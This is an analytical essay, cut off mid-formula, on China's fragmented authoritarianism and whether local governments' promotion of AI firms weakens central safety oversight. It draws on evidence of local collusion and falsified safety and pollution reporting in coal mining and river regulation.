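# Fragmented authoritarianism and local-government promotion of AI in China

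## Central and local government in China, and who regulates AI

Fragmented authoritarianism is a theory of how the People's Republic of China makes policy. According to the theory, the top leaders of the Communist Party set a direction, and ministries and local governments bargain over the content and alter it as they carry it out. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1980s, mostly by studying large investment projects, and it has since been applied to artificial intelligence (AI). Provinces, cities and urban districts compete for AI firms with subsidies, cheap computing power and equity investment, while central agencies write the safety rules and lead their enforcement. But local offices also enforce these rules, so a local government that has put money into a firm may help inspect it. One might infer that local incentives to promote AI weaken central safety oversight of the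 leading firms (the "weakening claim"). Whether this claim holds depends on who pays for industrial policy, who appoints officials, who enforces which rule, and how much the central government can observe.

### Two chains of command

China has five levels of government: the centre, 31 provincial-level units on the mainland, some 330 prefecture-level units (most of them cities), about 2,800 counties and urban districts, and the townships. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are cities with the rank of a province. "Local government" means everything below the centre, so the term covers both Guangdong, a province of more than 120 million people, and a single district of Shenzhen. At every level a party committee sits alongside the government, and the party secretary outranks the governor or mayor.

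Most local offices answer to two superiors. A provincial cyberspace office, for example, takes professional guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. It also belongs to the province's party apparatus, which controls its posts and budget. Chinese officials call the ministry's chain of command the line (*tiao*) and the local party and government the area (*kuai*). In most fields the area has more control, since it pays the salaries. The central government can change this by placing an agency under line authority alone, as it has long done with customs.

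Ministries and provinces hold equal rank, as Lieberthal and Lampton note in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), so a ministry cannot order a province to do something. If the two disagree, they strike a deal or take the matter to someone above them both. Cities and districts rank below ministries, so a ministry that cannot command Hubei province may still get its way with a district of Wuhan, Hubei's capital, as long as the province and the city do not object.

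Local governments do around 85 per cent of China's public spending. They keep about half of the value-added tax and 40 per cent of the corporate income tax paid by firms in their territory, and they lose that revenue if a firm moves away. Central leaders decentralised much of the budget in the 1980s. Localities then built up "extrabudgetary" funds outside the central budget, which, in Lieberthal's account, made many of them less sensitive to demands from above. A 1994 tax reform returned revenue to the central government but left localities with most of their spending duties. They filled the gap with land sales and borrowing, both of which have since run into trouble. By 2022 and 2023, some local governments were too indebted to pay salaries, according to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment. Local governments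 in that position have reason to want the tax revenue from a growing AI firm.

Industrial policy follows the same division. The central government publishes a plan with targets but little funding, and local governments find the money. When the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI development plan in 2017, much of the financing system already existed, and the plan directed it toward AI. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, including many in inland areas that private investors avoided.

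Although money is decentralised, the party controls officials' careers by appointing them from one level above. The central leadership picks provincial party secretaries and governors, provinces pick the leaders of their cities, and cities pick those of their districts. Superiors judge officials through what Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism* (*Harvard National Security Journal*), calls the Target-based Responsibility System, which dates from the 1980s and sets each official goals derived from central priorities. Superiors check whether officials have met their goals, largely regardless of how. Local leaders are therefore free to experiment with methods, but they also have a reason to neglect whatever their superiors do not measure.

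### Bargaining below the top

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg coined the term "fragmented authoritarianism" in *Policy Making in China* (1988). The clearest short version of the theory is still Lieberthal's introduction, four years later, to the volume with Lampton. He wrote that authority below the very peak of the system is "fragmented and disjointed". This is partly because each agency has its own function and many share a rank, so a large project needs the consent of several bodies that cannot command one another. The reforms of the 1980s increased this fragmentation. Leaders stopped purging people for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder for their own. Ministries had to produce feasibility studies, which they filled with evidence for the projects they already wanted. Agencies also had to earn part of their own income, and ideology did much less to discipline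 officials.

The result was bargaining, by which Lieberthal means negotiation over resources among units that can block one another. In his account, top leaders could redistribute power whenever they agreed to, and no law or constitutional rule prevented them. But the people below them limited their power in practice by ignoring or circumventing vague or inconsistent decisions, and could slow a project down by being unenthusiastic about it.

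The same introduction contains the strongest objection to the theory, which is that it grew out of one part of the state. Foreign scholars in the 1980s had good access to the economic bureaucracies but very little to the others. When contributors to the 1992 volume studied education, personnel management and the military, they found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that officials are more likely to bargain where tangible resources are at stake, where both sides need each other, and where the rules are neither fixed nor clear. He also wrote that fragmentation was worst from the ministries down to the provinces, and that power was highly concentrated above and below those levels.

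These limits matter for AI because it falls on both sides of the line Lieberthal drew. Subsidies, land, electricity and computing power are tangible resources, so ministries and localities probably bargain over them. Control of what a chatbot may say about Taiwan is part of propaganda, where the party's red lines are old and well known. If the 1992 findings still apply, local governments should have much more room to bend rules about industrial safety than rules about political content. Melanie Manion's chapter on the retirement of officials, as Lieberthal summarises it, supports this. The mid-level officials she studied treated a flexible policy as no policy at all, but complied when leaders gave them clear and detailed instructions. This suggests that vague safety rules would fail even where local officials had no motive to sabotage them.

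Andrew Mertha updated the theory two decades after it was proposed. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), he kept the idea that the agencies and regions enforcing a policy also reshape it, but argued that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials with only a marginal stake had learned to join in. He called these new participants policy entrepreneurs and traced their work through disputes over hydropower. In one, opponents of a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan recast a question of economic development as one of cultural heritage. That allowed the Cultural Relics Bureau, and behind it the Ministry of Culture, to join the dispute.

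A similar episode took place in AI in 2023. In April, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and Baidu, the search company, lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan report that the final version, released in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. But the journalists and activists Mertha described have lost much of their freedom to act since 2009. Central leaders used to learn what localities were hiding partly through press reports, so this loss affects how much they can find out today.

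### Do officials compete for promotion by raising growth?

Fragmentation gives local leaders room to favour a firm, and a second theory, the promotion tournament, explains why they would want to. In this theory, officials at the same level compete on a measure their superiors value, above all growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and those who do best are promoted. A mayor who attracts a prominent AI firm improves his city's figures relative to those of neighbouring cities. The theory makes the testable prediction that, among comparable officials, higher growth raises the probability of promotion.

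The best-known evidence in its favour is Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). Using data on the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, they found that better economic performance made promotion more likely and dismissal less likely. Many economists used this to explain China's growth, since it showed how an authoritarian government might give its officials incentives like those of a market.

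Later studies have not supported the claim that economic growth helps local leaders win promotion. In *Essays in Chinese political economy*, Michael Wiebe gathered data on the leaders of prefectures, one level below provinces, and found no relation between growth and promotion. He then re-examined the earlier studies in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021). Another study, *Meritocracy or Patronage*, used provincial data from 1978 to 2020. It also found that economic performance did not raise the chances of promotion, but that having worked with a central leader did.

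These findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and Zhou's period ends in 1995, and growth may have counted for more in those years than in the following twenty-five. But the findings make the tournament a weak basis for any argument about AI in the 2020s, especially one about cities and districts. The weakening claim can hold without it. Tax revenue and jobs are reason enough to court a firm, and an official may chase growth because he believes it will help him, whatever the regressions show. Xi Jinping evidently thinks some do, since in July 2025 he publicly criticised officials who chase ambitious projects to win promotion. If promotion depends on patronage, the implication for safety is less obvious, because an official who rises through loyalty will push AI hard or police it hard depending on what his patron wants.

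*The Limits of Meritocracy* is more relevant to safety than the work on growth is. It examines how mayors enforced the One Child Policy, a central rule that many of their residents hated. Mayors who reported better enforcement were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of enforcement that they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. This pattern fits a government that sincerely wants to reward performance but underestimates how much its subordinates can falsify the record. Safety inspections also produce records that subordinates can falsify.

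### Has Xi Jinping ended the fragmentation?

Lieberthal acknowledged in 1992 that a new strongman could redistribute authority. Xi, who became party leader in 2012, seems to be such a strongman, and scholars disagree about how much of the theory still holds. The Japan Forum on International Relations' essay *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) records that some think Xi's reforms expose the theory's limits, while others want to replace it. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard proposes the alternative term "integrated fragmentation" for a system in which real fragmenting forces operate inside a strong party-state.

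Those who see recentralisation can cite several developments. Xi has written security into law across fields from culture to the deep sea. The party has also pushed its cells into private business. By Wu's figures, 48 per cent of all registered companies had one in 2018 and 92 per cent of large companies had one in 2023, though the two figures count different sets of companies and so do not measure a rise. After DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in early 2025, the Zhejiang provincial authorities reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Singer and Sheehan read this as a sign of tighter state control, but it is slightly weak evidence of recentralisation because a provincial government did the screening. Zhejiang may have been carrying out a central security policy, protecting its most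 valuable firm from poaching, or quite possibly both.

The opposite reading is that the state remains fragmented and Xi merely disciplines its parts more harshly. UnHerd's *The myth of monolithic China* (2021) argues that central directives are loose enough for subordinates to interpret them in their own interest. Appointment, appraisal and discipline hold the system together, and Xi has used them to prosecute more than two million officials for corruption. The essay treats the scale of the purge as evidence of how far central control had slipped. *A Political Give and Take*, an interview published by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, describes overlapping powers among national agencies and the same overlap in the provinces. The interviewee says efforts to cut the number of national bodies have never really worked.

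In *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), Adam Bartley, a security researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, proposes a hybrid model. He argues that politics remains decentralised where growth and market incentives dominate, but that the party takes vertical control of technologies it classes as strategically vital, including semiconductors, advanced computing and AI, and makes firms, research institutes and local governments comply.

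His main example is the chip industry. Central planners set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, but by 2024 estimates put the actual figure at about 30 per cent. Local governments had spent freely, but on projects that promised local returns. American export controls then made the shortfall dangerous. He argues that from 2022 central bodies moved from encouraging local initiative to coordinating it, and that "policy entrepreneurship" in the provinces declined.

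The hybrid is plausible and predicts where control should be tight, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about safety. First, nearly everything Bartley cites concerns investment and production, and a central government can take control of chip supply without paying closer attention to whether deployed systems are safe. Vertical control aimed at winning a technological race could even make safety a lower priority. Second, his evidence for the shift consists largely of official documents that call for coordination, one of them from 2021, and of Xi's 2025 rebuke to local governments for reckless investment. The rebuke shows that Xi had not yet brought local officials under control.

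Wu includes technology firms, which the other accounts tend to leave out. He uses the term "techno-federalism" to describe how these firms act as regulators alongside the central and local governments, in the United States as well as in China. Chinese firms write platform rules that courts enforce, build the software that local courts and agencies run on, and take advantage of differences between jurisdictions. Local governments compete to offer them favourable conditions. Wu contrasts Shenzhen, whose AI plans stress rapid commercialisation, with Beijing, where the city government puts more weight on public services, social stability and security.

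Wu's strongest numbers come from a study by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. Between 2019 and 2021, the Hangzhou Internet Court handled about 94 per cent of China's e-commerce cases. Alibaba, which owns the shopping platform Taobao, is based in Hangzhou. The court held Taobao liable in 1 per cent of the cases and upheld the platforms' own rules and enforcement actions in more than 98 per cent. Wu sees home bias here, along with growing deference to platforms. Home bias is likely, but the figures alone cannot establish it, because many of the complaints may have been weak and few cases were decided elsewhere for comparison. The evidence also concerns commercial disputes rather than AI regulation. Wu infers a risk of looser oversight in Shenzhen from the city's plans for promoting AI, but he does not show that its inspectors are more lenient than Beijing's.

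According to Wu, central authorities may review, suspend, amend or spread any local experiment. They have always had the right to regulate local governments but have lacked the capacity to do so effectively. These legal powers alone therefore explain very little about any particular AI firm's case. One also has to find out whether central officials knew what was going on and had the staff and attention to act.

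### The central regulators and three kinds of safety

No single ministry governs AI. The CAC has the largest role in regulating AI that the public uses. It began by managing online content and expanded during the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, when it wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It also led the 2023 generative AI rules and runs the filing procedure (*bei'an*), an assessment that public-facing generative models must pass before launch.

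The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, mainly advocates growth. It signed the 2023 rules directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese officials read the order of signatures on a major regulation as a ranking that affects budgets and careers. The NDRC has also promoted a procedure that requires agencies to assess the economic effects of new regulations before adopting them.

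The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, and in 2021 it issued the national action plan for new data centres. It also acts as a regulator, overseeing telecommunications, approving vehicle models for sale and collecting reports of software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan and funds research. It was the leading AI agency until about 2020 and has since lost influence, but still has a role in the ethics review of research. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates cybercrime, supervises the security grading of computer networks and is responsible for road traffic. Wu notes that the ministry signed the algorithm rules with the CAC, MIIT and the market regulator. Singer and Sheehan decline to name a lead agency for the period since early 2025.

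How these bodies divide the work depends on what one means by safety, and in China the word covers at least three different things.

Content safety means preventing outputs that are illegal or politically forbidden. It was the CAC's original responsibility, and Chinese authorities have put more effort into it than into any other part of AI regulation, though the pressure varies even here. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may have come to fear chatbots less than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

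Product and cyber safety means preventing accidents, data leaks and security failures in systems already in use, such as a driverless taxi hitting a pedestrian or a software agent exposing a company's files. MIIT, the police, transport officials and the CAC share responsibility for it, and cities do much of the daily work.

Severe risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance help with building weapons, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Chinese attention to it is more recent. Before late 2022, "AI safety" in Chinese policy debate mostly referred to content. Senior academics with ties to the government then began to warn of catastrophe, and in July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In the months that followed, Singer and Sheehan saw no clear sign of a government-connected institution to do this. In early 2025 the China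 AI Safety and Development Association appeared, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes.

A firm can be strictly controlled in one of these respects and hardly at all in another. Provincial officials screen DeepSeek's investors, and its chatbot has to avoid forbidden topics. Neither requirement shows whether anyone in government tests if its models can help with weapons.

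### Four conditions

For the weakening claim to be true of a particular firm and a particular kind of safety, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The locality gains from the firm's growth.
2. The locality bears little of the cost if the firm causes harm.
3. The locality holds part of the power to enforce the safety rule.
4. The central government cannot see the lapse, or cannot correct it quickly.

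A simple inequality shows how they fit together. Let *G* be what the locality expects to gain by going easy on a firm, *C* the part of the expected harm that falls on the locality itself, and *P* the punishment it can expect from above, calculated as the probability that the centre finds out multiplied by the severity of the penalty. Leniency benefits the locality when *G* > *C* + *P*, provided the locality has some enforcement power it can choose not to use. Slow detection is therefore not enough to make leniency worthwhile if the penalty is ruinous, nor is a large gain if the victims are local residents.

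Gain is usually the easiest condition to establish, since governments announce their subsidies and stakes, but it is also the weakest evidence, because nearly every Chinese city gains from nearly every large firm within its borders. Who bears the harm depends on the kind of safety risk. A robotaxi accident happens on a local street, where residents can see and report it. A cyberattack carried out with a model's help may strike another province or country, and the developer's home city would suffer only a small fraction of the damage. On this condition alone, local governments should have the least incentive to guard against severe risks.

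Enforcement power differs by level of government. A district that pays a firm's rent may have no say over whether the firm's AI model reaches the public. The district can lobby for the firm, but that is a weaker form of influence than declining to inspect it. If a provincial office checks a product first and a national office checks it last, a bad product that the province lets through will reach the public only if the national office also misses the problem.

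How much the central government can see depends heavily on the product. An official in Beijing can test a public chatbot from a desk, which is unusual for something the government regulates. The official cannot easily tell from there how a developer secures its unreleased models, or whether a city recorded all of its robotaxi incidents. For that information the central government relies on reports from lower levels of government, and this kind of reliance gave the mayors in the One Child study their opportunity.

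Company influence and central government choice can also produce the same lax outcome. Wu emphasises the influence of firms, which affects central ministries as well as cities. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023, while China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and its economy was faltering. The pressure to do so came from scholars, companies and national economic worries, and the change did not require local governments to undermine central policy. A lapse supports the weakening claim only if the central government wanted stricter conduct than the locality delivered.

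## When local governments enforced safety rules on coal mines and polluters

The central government wanted stricter safety in coal mines than local governments enforced. By 2002 it had laws on mine safety and on workplace safety in general, yet 6,995 coal miners died that year, according to official figures in China Brief's *The Shanxi Coal Mine Blast and the Failure of Safety Governance*. The United States mined a little under half as much coal as China in 2007, but Nie and Jiang (2011), in *政企合谋与矿难* (roughly, "Government–Business Collusion and Mining Disasters"), count more than a hundred times as many deaths in Chinese mines as in American ones over about five years. *Bone and Blood*, a report by the Hong Kong labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, describes collusion between mine owners and local officials. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*,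 quote a spokesman for the central work-safety regulator who said much the same in 2013.

Central officials have an interest in blaming local ones, so their accusation alone proves little. Economists have since tested it against records of deaths, emissions and officials' careers, and have found two separate failures: local officials let mines and factories run when they know they are dangerous, and they report false figures to their superiors to hide the danger. The usual remedy for lax enforcement is to make safety figures count toward promotion, which gives officials a new reason to falsify them.

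### Coal mines under provincial control

The central government managed China's large state coal mines until 1998, when it handed them to the provinces. In 2003 it raised the work-safety and mine-safety inspectorates to the rank of agencies directly under the State Council, which separated them from local governments and from coal production. Researchers can therefore compare the same provinces under the arrangements in place before 1998, between 1998 and 2003, and after 2003.

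Nie and Jiang studied collusion using deaths in the large state mines from 1995 to 2005. Nobody records collusion, so they used three facts about the vice-governor in charge of safety in each province: whether he was a native of the province, whether he was in the fifth year of his term, and whether he was over 50. A native presumably has friends and relatives in local business, and an official who is older or has been in his post for a long time has had time to form such ties or has less to lose. These facts had no significant relation to the death rate between 1995 and 1997, when the centre ran the mines. They were associated with significantly higher death rates between 1998 and 2002, when the provinces managed the mines, but the relation was no longer significant once the inspectorates were independent.

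The pattern fits collusion better than incompetence, because whether the vice-governor was a native mattered only while the province had both the mines and influence over the inspectors. If native vice-governors were merely less competent, we would expect more miners to have died under them in all three periods.

Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, reached a similar result. Death rates rose with decentralisation, and rose more where the regulator came from the locality. In the model in their earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), the local government lets a firm choose a more dangerous and more profitable production method, and does so more readily when the press is unlikely to report the deaths.

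The two studies share an author, Huihua Nie, and cover the same years, so they are not independent. They also cover at most 31 provinces and one round of decentralisation, so the loss of significance after 2003 may partly reflect a short period with few observations. The provinces also managed these mines themselves, which gave them a more direct stake in output than a government that only taxes a private company.

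### Companies run by former officials

Fisman and Wang looked at individual firms instead of provinces. They collected data on 1,332 deaths between 2008 and 2013 at listed companies in mining, metals, chemicals, construction and similar industries. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. More than 90 per cent of the connected executives came from city government.

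Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, so the raw gap overstates the effect of connections. After adjusting for size, industry, province and several other factors, Fisman and Wang still found that the death rate was about three times as high at connected companies. They then compared death rates within each company before and after a former official joined or left. In this narrower sample, the rate was about twice as high when the company had a connected executive.

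They also searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations. In years without a worker's death, the press reported no violations at companies in the narrower sample when those companies had a connected executive, and reported them 4.6 per cent of the time when the companies did not. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference. In years when workers died, the press reported violations about 16 per cent of the time, whether or not the company had a connected executive. This suggests that connections keep inspectors away before a death but give little protection after one.

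Over the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the shares of connected firms fell more than 8 per cent relative to those of other firms. This counts against the idea that firms hire former officials because they expect accidents and want help with the consequences, since investors would then worry less about a death at a connected firm. In 19 of the 26 cases in which a company lost its connection in the year after a death, the former official moved to a senior job at another firm. Still, executives were not assigned to companies at random, and Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive.

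### Upstream and downstream of a monitoring station

The best evidence that local officials choose where to enforce rules comes from a study of rivers. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) examines neighbouring factories that faced different regulatory pressure for a reason unrelated to the factories themselves.

In the 1990s the environment ministry set up a national network of water-quality stations. It chose the sites by the depth, speed and width of the river, and at first used the readings mostly for science. In 2003 the ministry set a target for each station, and the readings began to affect officials' promotions. A station can detect only pollution that flows down to it, so a mayor who wants a better reading has a strong reason to clean up a factory one kilometre upstream but almost none to clean up one the same distance downstream.

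An ordinary comparison of strictly and loosely regulated factories would mislead, because strict cities may be richer or have newer industry. Near a station, however, the factories on both sides usually share a city government, a labour market and a river. He and colleagues took 161 stations with 17,726 industrial firms around them and estimated how productivity changes at the station itself. The equation, slightly simplified, is:

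*TFP = α₁·Down + α₂·Dist + α₃·(Down × Dist) + industry effect + station effect + error*

TFP is total factor productivity, the amount a firm produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It falls when a firm has to buy treatment equipment that adds nothing to output, so it can show how hard officials have pressed the firm. *Down* equals 1 for a firm downstream of the station and 0 for one upstream, and *Dist* is the firm's distance from the station. The terms containing *Dist* allow productivity to change gradually along the river, at a different rate on each side of the station. The industry and station effects remove average differences between industries, such as paper mills and dye works, and between stretches of river. α₁ then measures the sudden jump in productivity at the station.

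Polluting firms just upstream were at least 24 per cent less productive than those just downstream. In a separate set of factory records, upstream polluters discharged 52 to 57 per cent less organic pollution, as measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure for water.

A hidden difference between upstream and downstream firms could explain this result only if it also explained several other findings. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and opened in 2003. It did not exist in industries that pollute little, or for air pollutants, which a water station cannot detect. It faded within about five kilometres upstream, as one would expect if pollution disperses before reaching the station. He and colleagues found no gap when they repeated the analysis with the stations' locations shifted five kilometres along the river. They also followed the same firms over time, which rules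 out the possibility that productive polluters had moved downstream, and found a loss of 19 per cent among upstream polluters after 2003.

The last check concerns the officials' motives. By an unwritten rule, leaders of prefecture-level cities are too old for promotion once they reach 57. The productivity gap was large under party secretaries young enough to be promoted, but small and statistically insignificant under those near or past the age limit. The effect of economic growth on officials' careers remains in dispute, but these officials behaved as if water readings affected theirs.

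The same officials who made upstream factories install treatment plants left similar factories a few kilometres away alone, so the study also rules out the most charitable explanation for weak enforcement, that local governments lack the means. Officials were also selective upstream, where private firms bore the loss. He and colleagues found no significant effect on state-owned firms, although their sample contained few of them.

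### When safety figures count toward promotion

In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", which set the maximum number of accidental deaths in each of several categories. Officials who exceeded a ceiling damaged their chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared reported deaths with the ceilings. They found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, which suggests manipulation.

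Even a diligent province cannot control whether 99 or 101 people die in accidents, so among provinces that end the year close to a ceiling of 100 deaths, nearly as many should finish just above it as just below. If hardly any finish just above, someone has probably adjusted the count. A province nearing its limit could also save lives by closing dangerous mines in December, but the effect of closures is imprecise and could hardly produce a sharp drop exactly at the limit.

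Some of the improvement may still have been real. Deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. It is difficult to say how much further, because the officials who gained from a lower count also helped produce it. The same doubt applies to the official national toll from coal mining, which fell by 54 per cent between 2002 and 2008. In 2008 a mine owner in Hebei province nearly concealed an accident that had killed 35 people, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Fisman and Wang. The mayors in *The Limits of Meritocracy* had much the same opportunity to influence the figures when they reported on birth control.

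Cities reported their own air quality too, and the central government judged them partly by how many "blue-sky days" they had, when pollution stayed below a set limit. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined the daily levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, that cities reported from 2001 to 2010. In about half the cities, the data had a suspicious break at the limit.

This test can show that a city was cheating, but not by how much. The extent of the cheating became clearer when the central government replaced the old system with automatic monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used news reports to identify the exact day each city switched. Their data covered 123 cities and 654 stations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. They compared readings from just before and just after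 the switch, when the true air quality should have changed little on average. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

After air-quality monitoring was automated, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and these searches are a good predictor of purchases. False reporting had therefore harmed the public as well as misleading the central government, because residents who relied on the old figures thought the air was cleaner than it was and did less to protect themselves.

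### What helped, and how officials adapted

Automatic monitors also improved enforcement. The water stations formally belonged to the central government, but technicians at the older ones tested the water by hand, and local officials could pressure them. He and colleagues found a significantly larger gap between upstream and downstream firms at automatic stations, which send their results straight to the central government. Officials who could no longer influence the readings apparently had to reduce pollution instead. Because they did so upstream of the stations, automatic monitoring also made enforcement more uneven.

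Independent inspection seems to have worked in coal mining, if one accepts the evidence from after 2003. Nie and Jiang recommend independent inspectors, younger safety officials from outside the province, and more frequent moves between posts. All of these would make it harder for regulators and mine owners to come to trust each other.

From 2005, provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred regulators and other local officials from promotion if they missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted such rules between 2008 and 2013, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at politically connected companies and by 30 per cent at other companies. Deaths were falling nationally in those years, so the 30 per cent fall may have had little to do with the rules. The extra fall at connected companies is better evidence of the rules' effect, and in Fisman and Wang's regressions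 it was large enough to cancel the whole effect of connections. However, the rules also gave officials a reason to help favoured companies conceal deaths.

Once the rules were in force, connected companies' rate of fines for pollution was about 15 percentage points lower than that of other companies in the provinces with the rules, compared with almost no difference in provinces without them. Fisman and Wang infer that the companies kept using their connections, but to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules. This result is weaker than the one on deaths, and it is not statistically significant when they compare each company only with itself.

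Pollution rules produced similar shifts. Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that stricter limits in some places along the Yangtze pushed polluting industry upstream, where its discharges did more damage downstream. Officials also neglected pollutants for which they had no target. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Cai, Chen and Gong in which provinces allowed more polluting industry into their furthest downstream counties, so that the dirty water flowed into the next province.

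Despite this, the campaign did clean up rivers. Between 2002 and 2007 the average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-point scale. By 2007 industrial discharges of COD were 27.6 per cent below their 2000 level. He and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output over the seven years, and some of their estimates are nearly twice that. Each 10 per cent cut in discharges lowered the productivity of polluting firms by between 2 and 4 per cent. A local government that goes easy on a polluter is therefore protecting industrial output it values, and the centre was asking local governments to give up a considerable amount.

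In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman concluded from the death ceilings that anyone who designs such incentives should imagine being the inspector subject to them. The inspector can make workplaces safer or manipulate the measure, and the designer should expect some of both.

### Traces in the data

One sign of lax enforcement is that harm at otherwise equally dangerous sites varies with who enforces the rules, but it is hard to establish that sites are equally dangerous. Provinces that depended heavily on coal were more likely to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, so a simple comparison of provinces with and without the rules would partly compare mining regions with other regions. Penalties can provide clearer evidence. In 2004, factories just upstream of a water station paid more in discharge fees than factories just downstream, although they discharged less.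 If the government had applied the same standard to both, the downstream factories would have paid more.

When officials falsify reports to meet a target, too many results fall just within it and too few just outside. Investigators can look for this pattern without independent measurements if the target has a sharp threshold and officials are rewarded for meeting it. But careless officials are easier to catch this way than careful ones. Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious reports tended to occur on days when false reporting was hardest to detect, so figures that show no such pattern are only weak evidence of honesty.

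A sudden jump in reported figures is harder to disguise, whether it follows a change in who takes the measurements or heavier penalties for concealment. Air pollution readings jumped when machines replaced local reporting, and company accounts changed even more. Before 2008, Chinese firms faced only small penalties for failing to disclose a death at work. When the rules became stricter, the share of companies in Fisman and Wang's sample that reported at least one death rose eightfold from 2007 to 2008. Work can hardly have become that much more dangerous in a year, so most companies with a death to report in 2007 had probably not disclosed it, and their accounts for that year looked the same as those of companies where nobody had died.

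## Provincial AI plans and city AI laws after 2017

Safety rules for mines and rivers reduced local output, and officials often enforced them selectively. The central government's first long-term plan for AI gave local governments a chance to increase output. The State Council issued this New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 and divided it into three stages. China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The "core" AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. "Associated" industries, which grow through the use of AI, were to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2020 and 5 trillion by 2025.

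Provinces had to respond to the plan but had some freedom in how they did so, so their responses show which central aims they shared. The responses show less about whether provinces obeyed safety rules, because few existed. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of ambitious goals and minimal regulation.

### What the provinces wrote about

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, compared the national plan with 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued their own long-term AI plans. Hainan, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Shanxi, Tibet and Xinjiang had not.

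The national plan treats AI as a strategic technology first and a source of growth second. It mentions international competition or national competitiveness 14 times, defence 11 times and national security 8 times. All the provincial documents together mention international competition or national competitiveness 11 times, defence 14 times and national security 4 times. Even if these counts cover only the 24 long-term plans, that is one mention of national security for every six plans. The documents from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Gansu and Heilongjiang use none of these terms. Most of the references to defence concern uses of AI in military industry and come from provinces with a lot of that industry, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan.

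Provinces were more interested in competing with one another. One of the main reasons Anhui gave for its plan was that other provinces already had AI plans and were seeking an advantage. Provinces also changed the research agenda. Central planners worried that China lacked basic theory and core algorithms, but provincial documents referred far more often to services, applications and enterprises. Yunnan promised to speed up "applied basic research".

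These counts are good evidence of what provincial leaders hoped to gain from AI but poor evidence about safety. The national plan introduces national security in a discussion of China's position among rival powers, which is hardly a province's responsibility. A government can also leave safety out of an industrial plan and enforce it through another office. Shanghai's AI plan does not mention national security, yet in 2025 local authorities inspected the algorithms of internet platforms and told 12 of them to correct faults, according to MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025). Some had failed to disclose how they compiled their lists of trending topics. The city's internet regulator has since published figures on its part in a national campaign against AI misuse, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under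 Beijing's enforcement drive*.

### Which provinces moved fast

Khanal and colleagues also wanted to know why some provinces responded sooner, or with more policies, than others. Thirty cases are too few for most statistical methods, so they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome. They scored each province from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to a set, such as "provinces with strong AI companies". A score above 0.5 means the province is more in the set than out of it.

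They scored every province except Tibet on four conditions: the strength of its AI companies, the strength of its universities and research institutes, its income per head, and its political authority. For the last, they used an index of how many full members of the party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked in the province. A province's score for a combination of conditions is the lowest of its scores for the separate conditions. Researchers then calculate how consistently the combination goes with the outcome:

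*consistency = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Xᵢ*

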